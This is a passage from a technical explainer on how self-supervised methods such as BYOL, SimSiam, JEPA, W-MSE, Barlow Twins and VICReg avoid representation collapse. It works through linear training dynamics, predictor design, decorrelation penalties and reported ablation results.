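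V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video, is closer to BYOL. Its encoder sees a video with some patches removed, and a predictor estimates the representation of the missing patches. The loss uses a stop-gradient and a moving average of the encoder's weights to prevent collapse, according to *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The original V-JEPA measured the error by absolute differences (*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025), so the method doesn't depend on BYOL's cosine loss either.

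The evidence on whether these devices are enough for JEPA models is mixed. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) cites Mo and Tong (2024), who found that the moving average in I-JEPA, the image version, doesn't reliably prevent complete collapse and therefore added variance and covariance penalties. The EEG paper trained its own models on brain recordings with a moving-average teacher and no penalty against collapse. It monitored every run for signs of collapse, such as a prediction loss below 0.001 within the first 500 steps, and found none.

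*Rethinking JEPA* (2025) trains a video model without a moving average or a stop-gradient. It first trains a teacher to reconstruct pixels, then freezes it and trains a student to predict its outputs. The method needs neither device because a frozen teacher can't drift towards a constant. This resembles BYOL's experiment with a fixed random target, except that the teacher has already learned something useful.

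*LeVJEPA* (2026) drops the moving average, stop-gradient and predictor, and trains a single encoder with an agreement loss and a penalty on the distribution of its embeddings. Its developers report that it matches or beats V-JEPA 2 with the same data and number of passes, using 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. At equal computation, it scored 7.6 points higher than the strongest video baseline on ImageNet but was only competitive with it on tests of motion. BYOL's devices may therefore still have some advantage in learning about motion, which is what distinguishes video from still images.

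## Why asymmetric training does not reach the constant solution

A theory of why BYOL and SimSiam avoid collapse has to show why weight updates move a network away from a constant output when it starts near one. The developers of each method proposed an explanation, but neither has held up well. A later analysis of a linear network explains much more, though it leaves out several features of the real methods.

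### BYOL: the argument from a perfect predictor

Grill and colleagues begin by assuming that BYOL's predictor is always optimal. Under squared error, the best prediction of a target embedding $z'$ from an online embedding $z$ is the average of $z'$ given $z$. The remaining loss is the variance that $z$ leaves unexplained:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(z'_i \mid z)\right].$$

Suppose half of all images have a target of 1 and the other half have a target of -1. If the online network gives every image the same embedding, the predictor's best output is 0 and the loss is 1, compared with a loss of 0 if the network separates the two halves. Constant embeddings therefore give the highest possible loss when the target is held fixed, so Grill and colleagues suggested that constant solutions are unstable. The stop-gradient prevents training from adjusting the target to reduce this loss,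 which would favour collapse because a constant target has no variance.

The argument doesn't rule out embeddings that shrink toward a constant. Multiplying all the online embeddings by 0.001 doesn't change the unexplained variance, because an optimal predictor can multiply them by 1,000 to compensate. The loss therefore stays the same as the embeddings shrink and jumps only when they become exactly constant. With an optimal predictor, the loss doesn't push the network to enlarge small differences between the embeddings of different images, and weight decay would keep shrinking them.

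Tian, Chen and Ganguli tested the assumption in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*. They trained BYOL with a ResNet-18 on STL-10, which has ten classes, and set the linear predictor to its computed optimum at every batch. After 100 epochs, accuracy was about 41%, compared with 74% to 75% when the linear predictor was trained by gradient descent. Setting the predictor to its optimum only every second, third or fifth batch gave about 35%.

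This result is evidence against perfect prediction being the reason BYOL learns well, but it doesn't prove that a perfect predictor leads to collapse. The score was still above the 10% expected from guessing. The predictor was also only approximately optimal, because the team estimated it from running averages and added regularisation. Grill and colleagues' run with the best linear predictor for each batch also avoided complete collapse.

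### SimSiam: alternating between weights and targets

Chen and He suggested that SimSiam implicitly solves a problem with two sets of unknowns, the network's weights $\theta$ and a separate target vector $\eta_x$ for each image $x$:

$$L(\theta, \eta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(T(x)) - \eta_x\|^2,$$

where $T$ is a random augmentation. With the weights fixed, the best target for an image is its average embedding over all augmentations. With the targets fixed, the program trains the weights, and no gradient flows into the targets because they are just stored numbers. K-means clustering alternates in a similar way between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres.

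On this account, SimSiam uses one augmented view to roughly estimate the average embedding and updates the targets after every training step. The predictor compensates by predicting the average embedding from a single view. Chen and He found that keeping the same targets for 10 or 100 steps worked slightly better than ordinary SimSiam, which fits this account.

A constant target for every image also minimises $L$. Chen and He acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. They offer only the intuition that a randomly initialised network doesn't start with constant targets, and that alternating updates may not easily reach constant targets because the updates never adjust the targets of all images jointly.

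Zhang and colleagues (2022) also rejected Chen and He's account of the predictor in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* Wen and Li (2022) report in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that Zhang and colleagues found that a predictor made of a single bias layer can prevent collapse. A bias layer adds the same vector to every embedding, so it can't estimate a different average for each image. Zhang and colleagues instead divide each embedding into a part that all images share and a remainder, and look for the components of the gradient that reduce the shared part.

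### A linear version of BYOL

Tian and colleagues replace each network with a single matrix: $W$ for the online encoder, $W_a$ for the target and $W_p$ for the predictor. There are no biases or nonlinear functions, and the loss is the squared distance between $W_pWx_1$ and $W_ax_2$, with a stop-gradient on the target. With large batches and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dW_p}{dt} = \alpha_p\big[-W_pW(X+X') + W_aX\big]W^\top - \eta W_p,$$

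$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W_p^\top\big[-W_pW(X+X') + W_aX\big] - \eta W,$$

$$\frac{dW_a}{dt} = \beta(W - W_a).$$

$X$ measures how much images differ after averaging each one over its augmentations, and $X'$ measures how much the views of a single image differ. $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, $\eta$ is the weight decay, and $\beta$ is how fast the target follows the encoder. Setting $W_a = W$ gives SimSiam.

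An example with one input dimension shows why the predictor matters. Suppose images have variance 1 and augmentation adds noise of variance 0.25. The best linear prediction of a second view from the first is then $1/1.25 = 0.8$ times the first view, because part of the first view is noise. Without a predictor, training moves the encoder towards 0.8 times its current output, but the target shrinks along with it, so the output approaches zero. A predictor with weight 0.8 applies this factor instead, so the encoder's output can stay the same size.

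The equations give the same result. Without a predictor, $W_p = I$, and SimSiam's encoder follows

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -W(X' + \eta I),$$

which drives $W$ to zero if there is weight decay or if the augmentation adds noise in every direction. Replacing the target view with its exact average over augmentations doesn't change this equation. In the linear model, a perfect estimate of the average therefore doesn't do the predictor's job, contrary to what Chen and He's hypothesis suggests. Their version that avoided collapse without a predictor used averages of past embeddings, which came from older weights.

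### Removing the stop-gradient

Without the stop-gradient, the gradient also moves the target towards the prediction. For SimSiam, the encoder's equation becomes

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -(W_p^\top W_p + I)WX' - (W_p - I)^\top(W_p - I)WX - \eta W.$$

None of the three terms can increase the size of $W$. The first shrinks it wherever augmentation adds noise, the second wherever the predictor differs from the identity, and the third everywhere. If the combined rate of shrinkage stays above some positive number $\lambda_0$, the size of $W$ is at most $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$ times its starting value, so it goes to zero. Any weight decay guarantees this, as does augmentation noise in every direction.

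In the one-dimensional example, take a predictor weight of 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.1. With the stop-gradient, the encoder weight $w$ changes at the rate $0.5(1 - 1.25 \times 0.5)w - 0.1w \approx +0.09w$. Without it, the rate is

$$-\big[0.25(0.5^2 + 1) + (0.5 - 1)^2 + 0.1\big]w \approx -0.66w.$$

The weights and the loss are the same in both cases, but the encoder grows in one and shrinks in the other.

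### How the predictor and encoder align

The full equations are still too complicated to solve, so Tian and colleagues make three more assumptions. The target is always a multiple of the encoder, $W_a = \tau W$. Images have variance 1 in every direction, and augmentation adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The predictor is a symmetric matrix.

Let $F = WW^\top$, which is the covariance of the embeddings apart from augmentation noise. Two symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors exactly when the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the difference $D = FW_p - W_pF$ measures how far apart the eigenvectors of the predictor and the embeddings are. It changes at the rate

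$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -DK - KD, \qquad K = (1+\sigma^2)\left(\frac{\alpha_p}{2}F + W_p^2\right) - \tau W_p + \frac{3}{2}\eta I.$$

If every eigenvalue of $K$ stays above some positive number, $D$ shrinks exponentially to zero. The predictor and the embeddings then have the same principal directions, and each direction evolves independently of the others. This alignment also appeared in experiments that trained BYOL with a ResNet-18 on STL-10, both with a symmetric predictor and with an ordinary one.

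### One direction worked through

After alignment, each shared direction, or mode, has a predictor weight $p$ and an embedding variance $s$, which follow

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha_p s\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p\big] - \eta p,$$

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2ps\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p\big] - 2\eta s.$$

Combining the equations gives $s = p^2/\alpha_p + c\,e^{-2\eta t}$, where $c$ depends on the starting weights. Weight decay gradually removes the effect of $c$, so $s$ approaches $p^2/\alpha_p$ and the encoder and predictor become balanced. This prevents the predictor from learning the task on its own while the encoder learns nothing.

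Take an augmentation variance of 0.25, a weight decay of 0.1, equal learning rates ($\alpha_p = 1$), a target scale of $\tau = 1$ and balanced weights. The predictor weight then follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1 - 1.25p) - 0.1p.$$

It stops changing at $p = 0$ and at the solutions of $1.25p^2 - p + 0.1 = 0$:

$$p = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 0.5}}{2.5} \approx 0.117 \text{ or } 0.683.$$

| Starting predictor weight | Initial rate of change | Final value |
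|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | -0.0027 | 0 |
| 0.10 | -0.0013 | 0 |
| 0.20 | +0.0100 | 0.683 |
| 0.50 | +0.0438 | 0.683 |
| 0.80 | -0.0800 | 0.683 |

A mode collapses if its $p$ starts below about 0.117. If $p$ starts above that, it settles near 0.683, with an embedding variance of about 0.47. The threshold exists because growth is proportional to $p^2$ when $p$ is small, while weight decay is proportional to $p$. The constant solution is therefore stable in this model when there is weight decay, and training avoids it only in modes that start above the threshold.

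Raising the weight decay brings 0.117 and 0.683 closer together. They meet when

$$\eta = \frac{\tau^2}{4(1+\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{5} = 0.2,$$

and above this value every mode collapses, wherever it starts.

In an appendix, Tian and colleagues let directions differ in variance and noise. If weight decay is added to those equations, with balanced weights and $\tau = 1$, a direction with image variance $a$ and noise variance $c$ is eliminated when the weight decay exceeds $a^2/(4(a+c))$. In the earlier example, this limit is 0.8 for shape (image variance 4, noise variance 1) and about 0.06 for colour (image variance 1, noise variance 3). A weight decay of 0.1 would therefore eliminate colour but could leave shape.

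### Testing the model against the ablations

The model explains some otherwise puzzling results from BYOL and SimSiam. Without weight decay, a mode is certain to avoid collapse if its starting variance $s$ is above $p^2/\alpha_p$. At $p = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.25 when the learning rates are equal and 0.025 when the predictor learns ten times faster, so a fast predictor makes collapse less likely.

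A predictor can also learn too fast. If its weight grows from 0.1 to 0.8, the embedding variance grows by $0.63/\alpha_p$, where $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. A predictor that learns 100 times faster than the encoder therefore leaves the encoder almost unchanged. Tian and colleagues use this to explain why plugging in the optimal predictor worked poorly. Under their assumptions, an exactly optimal predictor has $p = \tau/(1+\sigma^2)$, which makes the expression in brackets zero. The gap in BYOL's original argument is that the encoder then receives no gradient and only weight decay acts on it.

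The moving-average target lags behind the encoder when the encoder is growing quickly, so $\tau$ is small at first and rises towards 1. A small $\tau$ helps the predictor and embeddings stay aligned. With a weight decay of 0.04, a balanced mode at $p = 0.2$ gives $K$ an eigenvalue of -0.065 if $\tau = 1$, so alignment fails, but +0.035 if $\tau = 0.5$. However, a small $\tau$ also raises the threshold below which modes collapse, from about 0.04 to 0.11.

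To test this, the team trained BYOL on STL-10 with a linear predictor, with and without the moving average:

| Predictor and weight decay | With moving average | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay on all layers | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Symmetric, weight decay on all layers | 75.1% | 36.6% |
| Symmetric, weight decay on predictor only | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Symmetric, no weight decay | 71.8% | 43.0% |

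The symmetric predictor fails without the moving average, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts two fixes, and both worked: applying weight decay only to the predictor, which slows it relative to the encoder, and raising the predictor's learning rate.

However, an ordinary predictor barely needed the moving average. On ImageNet, SimSiam scored 68.1% with an unconstrained linear predictor and 0.1% when the predictor had to be symmetric. The symmetry assumption that makes the equations solvable therefore excludes the version of SimSiam that works. Tian and colleagues leave the asymmetric case to future work.

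### DirectPred

If the predictor works by aligning with the embeddings and staying balanced with the encoder, it should be possible to compute one instead of training it. Tian and colleagues call this method DirectPred. The program keeps a running average of the correlation matrix of the predictor's inputs, finds its eigenvectors and eigenvalues $s_j$, and builds a predictor with the same eigenvectors and the weights

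$$p_j = \sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon \max_i s_i.$$

The square root comes from the balance between $s$ and $p^2$. The small second term raises the weakest modes so that they learn faster.

| Predictor for BYOL on ImageNet | 60 passes | 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, linear | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| DirectPred | 64.4% | 72.4% |
| Trained, two layers | 64.7% | 72.5% |

The 60-pass and 300-pass runs also differ in optimiser, batch size and form of loss, so only scores within a column are comparable. DirectPred matches the standard two-layer predictor without training any predictor weights. Its lead over a trained linear predictor may be smaller than 2.5 points, because Grill and colleagues reached 71.5% with a trained linear predictor in their 300-pass run.

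DirectPred and the plugged-in optimum both compute a linear predictor from running statistics, but on STL-10 DirectPred scored about 78% and the optimum scored 41%. More accurate prediction evidently does not explain DirectPred's higher score. DirectPred gives larger weights to directions in which the embeddings already vary more, while the optimum in the linear model treats all directions alike.

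In another test, the team subtracted a positive constant from each $s_j$ before taking the square root, which set the predictor's weakest weights to zero. Accuracy was very poor when they did this at every batch, which fits the prediction that modes with very small predictor weights collapse. Accuracy recovered to about 75% when they computed the predictor only every second batch and used ordinary gradient updates in between.

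### What the linear model leaves unproved

The linear model has no biases, so the only constant it can output is zero. Real networks can output any constant, and BYOL and SimSiam normally compare only the directions of embeddings. Proving that $W$ does or doesn't shrink to zero therefore gives little information about whether all the embeddings will end up pointing the same way.

The model also doesn't establish that ordinary training starts from weights that avoid collapse. A random predictor may have many weights below the collapse threshold, or negative ones. The alignment theorem has a similar limitation. It requires $K$ to stay positive throughout training, but $K$ depends on the weights that the theorem is supposed to describe.

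In the model, modes don't compete for capacity once they have aligned, so the model can't explain why SimSiam loses dimensions in a narrow network when the dataset grows. Explaining this would require a theory of how a nonlinear network of limited width divides its capacity between features.

In *Implicit Variance Regularization in Non-Contrastive SSL*, Halvagal and colleagues (2023) compared squared-distance and cosine-similarity losses for linear predictors computed from the embeddings. Both losses prevent collapse by implicitly controlling the variance of the embeddings, though through different dynamics. In Tian and colleagues' equations without weight decay, for example, a mode's variance grows while $p$ is below $\tau/(1+\sigma^2)$ and shrinks when $p$ is above it. Halvagal and colleagues also found that modes with small eigenvalues learn more slowly, and designed losses that make all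 modes learn at a similar rate. Training with these losses did not require the moving average.

Asymmetric training also appears to remove correlations between dimensions. Liu, Suganuma and Okatani, in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (2022), tracked the correlation matrix of features from ImageNet validation images. With BYOL and SimSiam, it moved towards the identity matrix during training, as it did with methods that penalise correlation explicitly. The isotropic linear model behaves similarly, because all the modes that avoid collapse settle at the same variance.

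Liu and colleagues derived a constraint from the linear dynamics and used it as an explicit penalty in place of the stop-gradient, while also standardising the features. Their method's accuracy on ImageNet was comparable to that of BYOL and SimSiam. An explicit penalty can therefore replace the stop-gradient, though the stop-gradient may have other effects besides decorrelation.

### Predictors that start as the identity

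Wen and Li argue that alignment at the end of training can't explain what the predictor does. They initialized a linear predictor as the identity matrix and trained only its off-diagonal entries. It achieved accuracy comparable to the usual two-layer predictor on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The off-diagonal entries first grew and then shrank, and in many cases the predictor returned to roughly the identity.

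The identity matrix is aligned with any set of embeddings, so the alignment criterion was met at both the start and the end of training. Yet keeping the predictor as the identity throughout training gave much worse results, so the predictor's contribution must have come in between. The predictors were also clearly asymmetric early in training, when the encoder learns most of its features, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they didn't become symmetric later.

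One theoretical analysis uses a small nonlinear network and data with one strong and one weak feature. It proves that without a predictor, every neuron learns only the strong feature, which is dimensional collapse, even if batch normalisation prevents complete collapse.

Suppose neuron A learns the strong feature before neuron B does. A trainable predictor can then use A's output to predict the strong feature in B's target, so B has less need to learn that feature itself. Wen and Li call this the substitution effect. The substituted feature becomes a factor in B's gradient that speeds up B's learning of the weak feature, which they call the acceleration effect. After the neurons have learned both features, the predictor returns to the identity.

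This account explains how a predictor prevents that outcome, which the linear theory of Tian and colleagues doesn't address directly. The proof for this account covers only two features. In that setting, acceleration requires both the stop-gradient and normalised outputs, and if either is missing, all the neurons concentrate on the strong feature. BYOL still learned well without scaled embeddings, so normalising the output may be less important in a full-sized network.

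### Inputs that fit more than one target

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, by Yao, Li and Liu, uses no network. It gives each sample and each class label an embedding that training can move freely, and the loss is the squared distance between each sample's embedding and its label's. If each sample belongs to exactly one class, each class contracts to its own point, and nothing pulls different classes together.

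Collapse begins when some samples fit several classes. Let a fraction $r$ of the samples have a link to every label. Each of these samples settles at the average label $\bar v$ and pulls all the labels towards it. At rest, every label $v_i$ must satisfy

$$v_i = (1-r)v_i + r\bar v,$$

which means $v_i = \bar v$ for any $r$ above zero. If 5% of samples are ambiguous, the labels approach each other about 20 times more slowly than ordinary samples approach their labels. Training can therefore look successful for a long time before it collapses. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern with real networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell while the loss kept decreasing.

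They then added a linear predictor $W$, which both samples and labels pass through, and a stop-gradient. The condition at rest becomes

$$\big[W^2 - (1-r)I\big]v_i = r\bar v.$$

All the labels must coincide in directions where $W^2$ has an eigenvalue of 1, but they can differ in directions where the eigenvalue is $1-r$, provided they average to zero. As in Tian and colleagues' model, the predictor absorbs shrinkage that would otherwise affect the embeddings. Adding a predictor alone doesn't prevent collapse, because without the stop-gradient, the labels could differ only if a certain matrix had an eigenvalue of $1/(1-r)$, which is above 1, and its eigenvalues can't exceed 1.

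In simulations with the stop-gradient, the labels usually stayed apart, and $W^2$ ended with eigenvalues near 1 and $1-r$, plus some near 0. A network trained on handwritten digits kept its accuracy for 200 passes. The proof shows that solutions with separate labels exist, but not that training will reach them. Yao and colleagues note that random variation between batches can occasionally cause collapse. They also leave out weight decay, which creates the collapse threshold in the linear BYOL model.

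The experiments use class labels, but the paper notes that treating each image as its own class gives ordinary training on augmented views. An ambiguous sample could then be a crop of plain grass that might have come from many photographs.

### Drive and decay

De Melo Costa and colleagues apply a similar analysis to JEPA models in *Drive vs. Decay* (2026). They hold the predictor fixed and ask whether a very small encoder weight grows or shrinks. In each direction, the target pulls the weight up with a strength $g$, the drive, and the penalty on large predictions pulls it down with a strength $d$, the decay. The growth rates $\lambda$ are the solutions of

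$$\lambda^2 + (\beta + d)\lambda + \beta d(1 - \mu) = 0, \qquad \mu = \frac{g}{d}.$$

If $\mu$ is above 1, the last term is negative, so one growth rate is positive and the weight moves away from zero. If $\mu$ is below 1, the weight shrinks back toward zero. Multiplying the predictor by $c$ multiplies the drive by $c$ and the decay by $c^2$, so a larger predictor lowers $\mu$.

With weight decay, the encoder grows only if the ratio of drive to decay, $\mu$, exceeds $1 + \eta/d$, where $d$ is the decay. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a predictor weight of 0.4 gives a drive of 0.4 and a decay of $1.25 \times 0.4^2 = 0.2$. The ratio is 2, above the required 1.5, so the encoder grows. A predictor weight of 0.1 gives a higher ratio, 8, but the decay is only 0.0125, which raises the required ratio to 9, so the encoder shrinks. The encoder grows for predictor weights between 0.117 and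 0.683, the same range as before, so the two theories give the same result in this case.

The drive-decay analysis and Tian and colleagues' explanation appear to disagree about the moving average. In the drive-decay analysis, $\beta$ changes how quickly a direction grows or shrinks, but not whether it grows or shrinks. That doesn't explain why BYOL normally fails without its moving average. The analysis covers only the escape from zero with a given predictor, while Tian and colleagues' explanation depends on how the predictor and encoder adapt to each other later.

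De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the ratio on more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data with linear encoders, varying the size of the initial predictor and the share of the input given to the encoder. When that share was large, accuracy relative to other runs on the same dataset fell from 0.87 with small initial predictors to 0.59 with large ones. The number of directions predicted by the theory to grow also correlated with the effective rank of the embeddings, at about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third.

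A ratio of 1 is less reliable as a boundary for learning. When the encoder saw little of the input and the predictor was small, the median ratio started at 2.46, well above 1, but effective rank fell from 11 to below 5 during training. In the same setting, a full transformer version started with a median ratio of only 0.21, and its effective rank rose from about 8 to 17. These figures are averages over groups of runs, and in theory one direction above 1 is enough for some learning. Still, the starting median ratio doesn't predict which network will keep more dimensions.

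The team also used the theory to design ResidualPred, a transformer predictor that starts close to the identity. It raised I-JEPA's linear probe accuracy from 64.6% to 68.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.1% to 42.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In a short trial on the full ImageNet, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 31.7%, but the advantage shrank when they trained three times as long.

On images, the evidence that ResidualPred works by changing the ratio is weaker. Measurements at the start of training didn't distinguish it from a standard predictor. The drive was higher with ResidualPred in all nine matched comparisons only after a few steps of training the predictor alone. With ResidualPred frozen at its starting weights, the representation collapsed and the whole gain disappeared, which agrees with Wen and Li's finding that an identity predictor has to be trained to be useful.

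## Variance and covariance penalties

BYOL and SimSiam control the spread of their embeddings only indirectly, through the way training updates the weights. Other methods control it through the training objective, which pushes the covariance matrix of the embeddings towards the identity matrix. The ones on the identity matrix's diagonal mean that every dimension varies across the batch, and the zeros elsewhere mean that no two dimensions are correlated. A constant output has zero variance, so the objective penalizes it, and these methods need no negative pairs, predictor or stop-gradient.

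### Whitening

Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, impose the requirement exactly. Their method, W-MSE, transforms each batch of embeddings so that its covariance matrix is the identity, and only then measures agreement. If the embeddings $v$ in a batch have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the transformed embeddings are

$$z = W(v - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

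This operation is called whitening. If two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, whitening divides the first by 2 and the second by 0.1. If dimensions are correlated, it also mixes them to remove the correlation. The program then scales each $z$ to length 1 and computes the squared distance between the $z$ vectors for views of the same image.

Shrinking the embeddings doesn't lower this loss, because whitening enlarges them again. When the embeddings are nearly constant, whitening magnifies whatever small differences remain, and the loss is low only if two views of an image share those differences. Exactly constant embeddings can't be whitened, because their covariance matrix is zero and has no inverse.

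Hua and colleagues found that standardising each dimension separately still allows dimensional collapse. When Ermolov and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, the loss reached 0 after 50 passes, but the probe scored only 68.15%, compared with about 92% for W-MSE. Hua and colleagues' loss stayed above 0, probably because they did not scale the embeddings to length 1. If all the dimensions are copies of one number, scaling leaves only the sign of that number, so two views match perfectly whenever their signs agree.

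Standardisation also fails if the network can undo it. Ordinary batch normalisation multiplies each standardised dimension by a learned scale, which training can reduce to zero. Adding a learned scale to Hua and colleagues' standardised network lowered its score from 70.85% to 10.00%, the same as guessing.

Whitening $d$ dimensions takes at least $d + 1$ embeddings, because $N$ embeddings span at most $N - 1$ dimensions after their mean is subtracted. Even that minimum is too few to be useful. With three images and two dimensions, whitening produces an equilateral triangle whatever the network has computed. W-MSE therefore whitens embeddings in groups of twice the number of dimensions, such as 128 embeddings with 64 dimensions each.

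Hua and colleagues instead split the dimensions into groups and whiten each group separately. This leaves correlations between groups, so they randomly reassign the dimensions to groups at every step. The reshuffling raised accuracy from 86.32% to 89.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.49% to 62.95% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, their method reached 65.18% after 200 epochs, below the 67.5% they quote for MoCo v2.

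On ImageNet, W-MSE reached 69.43% accuracy after 100 passes through the training data and 72.56% after 400, compared with 66.5% and 73.2% for BYOL. However, W-MSE used four views of each image, while BYOL used two. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, going from two views to four raised W-MSE's accuracy from 76.0% to 79.0%, so the extra views may account for its lead at 100 passes.

### Barlow Twins

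A penalty can encourage decorrelation without transforming the embeddings to enforce it. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation $C_{ij}$, across a batch, between dimension $i$ of the first view's embeddings and dimension $j$ of the second view's. Their loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

The diagonal part of the Barlow Twins loss falls as the two views agree more on each dimension, and the off-diagonal part falls as different dimensions become less correlated. The method is named after the neuroscientist H. Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy.

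The embeddings have 8,192 dimensions, so there are 8,191 off-diagonal entries for each diagonal one, and their total weight is large even with $\lambda = 0.005$. If all dimensions are copies of one another and the views agree, every correlation is 1. The diagonal term of the loss is then 0, but the off-diagonal term is $0.005 \times 8192 \times 8191 \approx 335{,}500$.

For a constant output, each correlation is 0 divided by 0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small number to the denominator, which makes the correlations 0 and the loss 8,192. If the two views' embeddings were unrelated, the diagonal term of the loss would be about the same.

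### VICReg's three terms

VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) introduced in *VICReg*, has separate terms for agreement, variance and covariance. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ hold the embeddings of the two views for a batch of $n$ images, each with $d$ dimensions. The agreement term is the mean squared difference:

$$s(Z, Z') = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z_i - z_i'\|^2.$$

The variance term penalises every dimension $z^j$ whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1:

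$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j) + 0.0001}\right).$$

It is a hinge, meaning that the penalty stays at 0 once the value passes the threshold. The covariance term uses the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $C(Z)$, computed with a divisor of $n - 1$:

$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j}\left[C(Z)\right]_{ij}^2.$$

The full loss is

$$25\,s(Z, Z') + 25\,[v(Z) + v(Z')] + 1\,[c(Z) + c(Z')].$$

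### What collapse costs

If VICReg's network gives every image the same embedding, the agreement and covariance terms are 0. Each dimension has variance 0, and VICReg adds 0.0001 before taking the square root, so the standard deviation is computed as $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$. The variance term is then $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$ for each branch, and the total loss is $25 \times (0.99 + 0.99) = 49.5$.

Suppose all $d$ dimensions are copies of one variable with variance 1. The variance term is 0, but every off-diagonal covariance is 1. There are $d(d-1)$ of these entries, so the covariance term is $d - 1$ for each branch. With 8,192 dimensions, the total for both branches is $2 \times 8191 = 16{,}382$.

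For comparison, take independent dimensions that each have variance 1 in a batch of 2,048 images, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two views. The mean squared difference is $2 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.2$. The covariance term is not quite 0, because independent variables show small chance correlations in any finite batch.

| Embeddings | Agreement cost | Variance cost | Covariance cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
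| Constant | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Copies of one number, variance 1 | 0 | 0 | 16,382 | 16,382 |
| Independent dimensions, variance 1 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |

A network with copied dimensions can reduce its loss by shrinking them, since the covariance term falls with the fourth power of the standard deviation. The total loss is lowest, at about 46.5, when the standard deviation is about 0.09. Such embeddings lie on a line, and their loss is nearly as high as that of constant embeddings. Embeddings that use all the dimensions have a much lower loss than either.

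The agreement formula in the VICReg paper sums over dimensions, but the paper's pseudocode averages over them, as above. The weight of 25 makes sense only with the average. With the sum, the agreement term for the independent dimensions in the last row would be about 41,000, and the constant would have a much lower total loss.

### Why the hinge uses the standard deviation

A hinge on the variance would also penalise a constant output, but it would resist collapse only weakly. For a dimension with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of the variance $\sigma^2$ with respect to $\sigma$ is $2\sigma$, which approaches 0 as $\sigma$ shrinks. The slope of $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 0.0001}$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 0.0001}$, which stays close to 1 until $\sigma$ is very small.

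| Standard deviation | Slope with VICReg's hinge | Slope with a hinge on the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The agreement term pulls views together, but this pull weakens as the embeddings shrink, because the distance between two views shrinks with them. VICReg's hinge on the standard deviation keeps a steady push, which outweighs the pull near a constant output for any reasonable weights. With a hinge on the variance, the push and the pull weaken at the same rate, so a large enough weight on agreement could make the constant output stable. Bardes and colleagues call the choice of standard deviation crucial and state that embeddings collapse when the variance is used instead, but they give no figures for that comparison.

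Neither hinge can move a network away from exactly constant output, because the gradient on each embedding is proportional to its distance from the mean, which is then 0.

### Removing one term at a time

Bardes and colleagues trained VICReg with different weights for 100 passes through ImageNet.

| Agreement weight | Variance weight | Covariance weight | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
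| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Collapse |
| 0 | 25 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Collapse |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 68.3% |

The covariance term can't prevent complete collapse, because the covariances of a constant are all 0. The variance term does prevent it, and adding the covariance term with suitable weights raises accuracy by 11 points. "Collapse" in the third row probably means the probe failed, since the variance term penalises constant embeddings even without an agreement term.

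Zbontar and colleagues found a similar pattern for Barlow Twins after 300 training epochs. Accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with only the diagonal part and 0.1% with only the off-diagonal part. The diagonal part resembles VICReg's agreement and variance terms combined, because computing a correlation standardises each dimension.

The failure with all three weights at 1 is harder to explain. A constant embedding has a loss of 1.98. Independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.4 have a loss of about 1.4, plus a little for disagreement between views, so the constant embedding isn't the minimum. Training must therefore fail to reach the better solution. Bardes and colleagues report that training becomes unstable if the agreement and variance weights are very different or if the covariance weight exceeds them.

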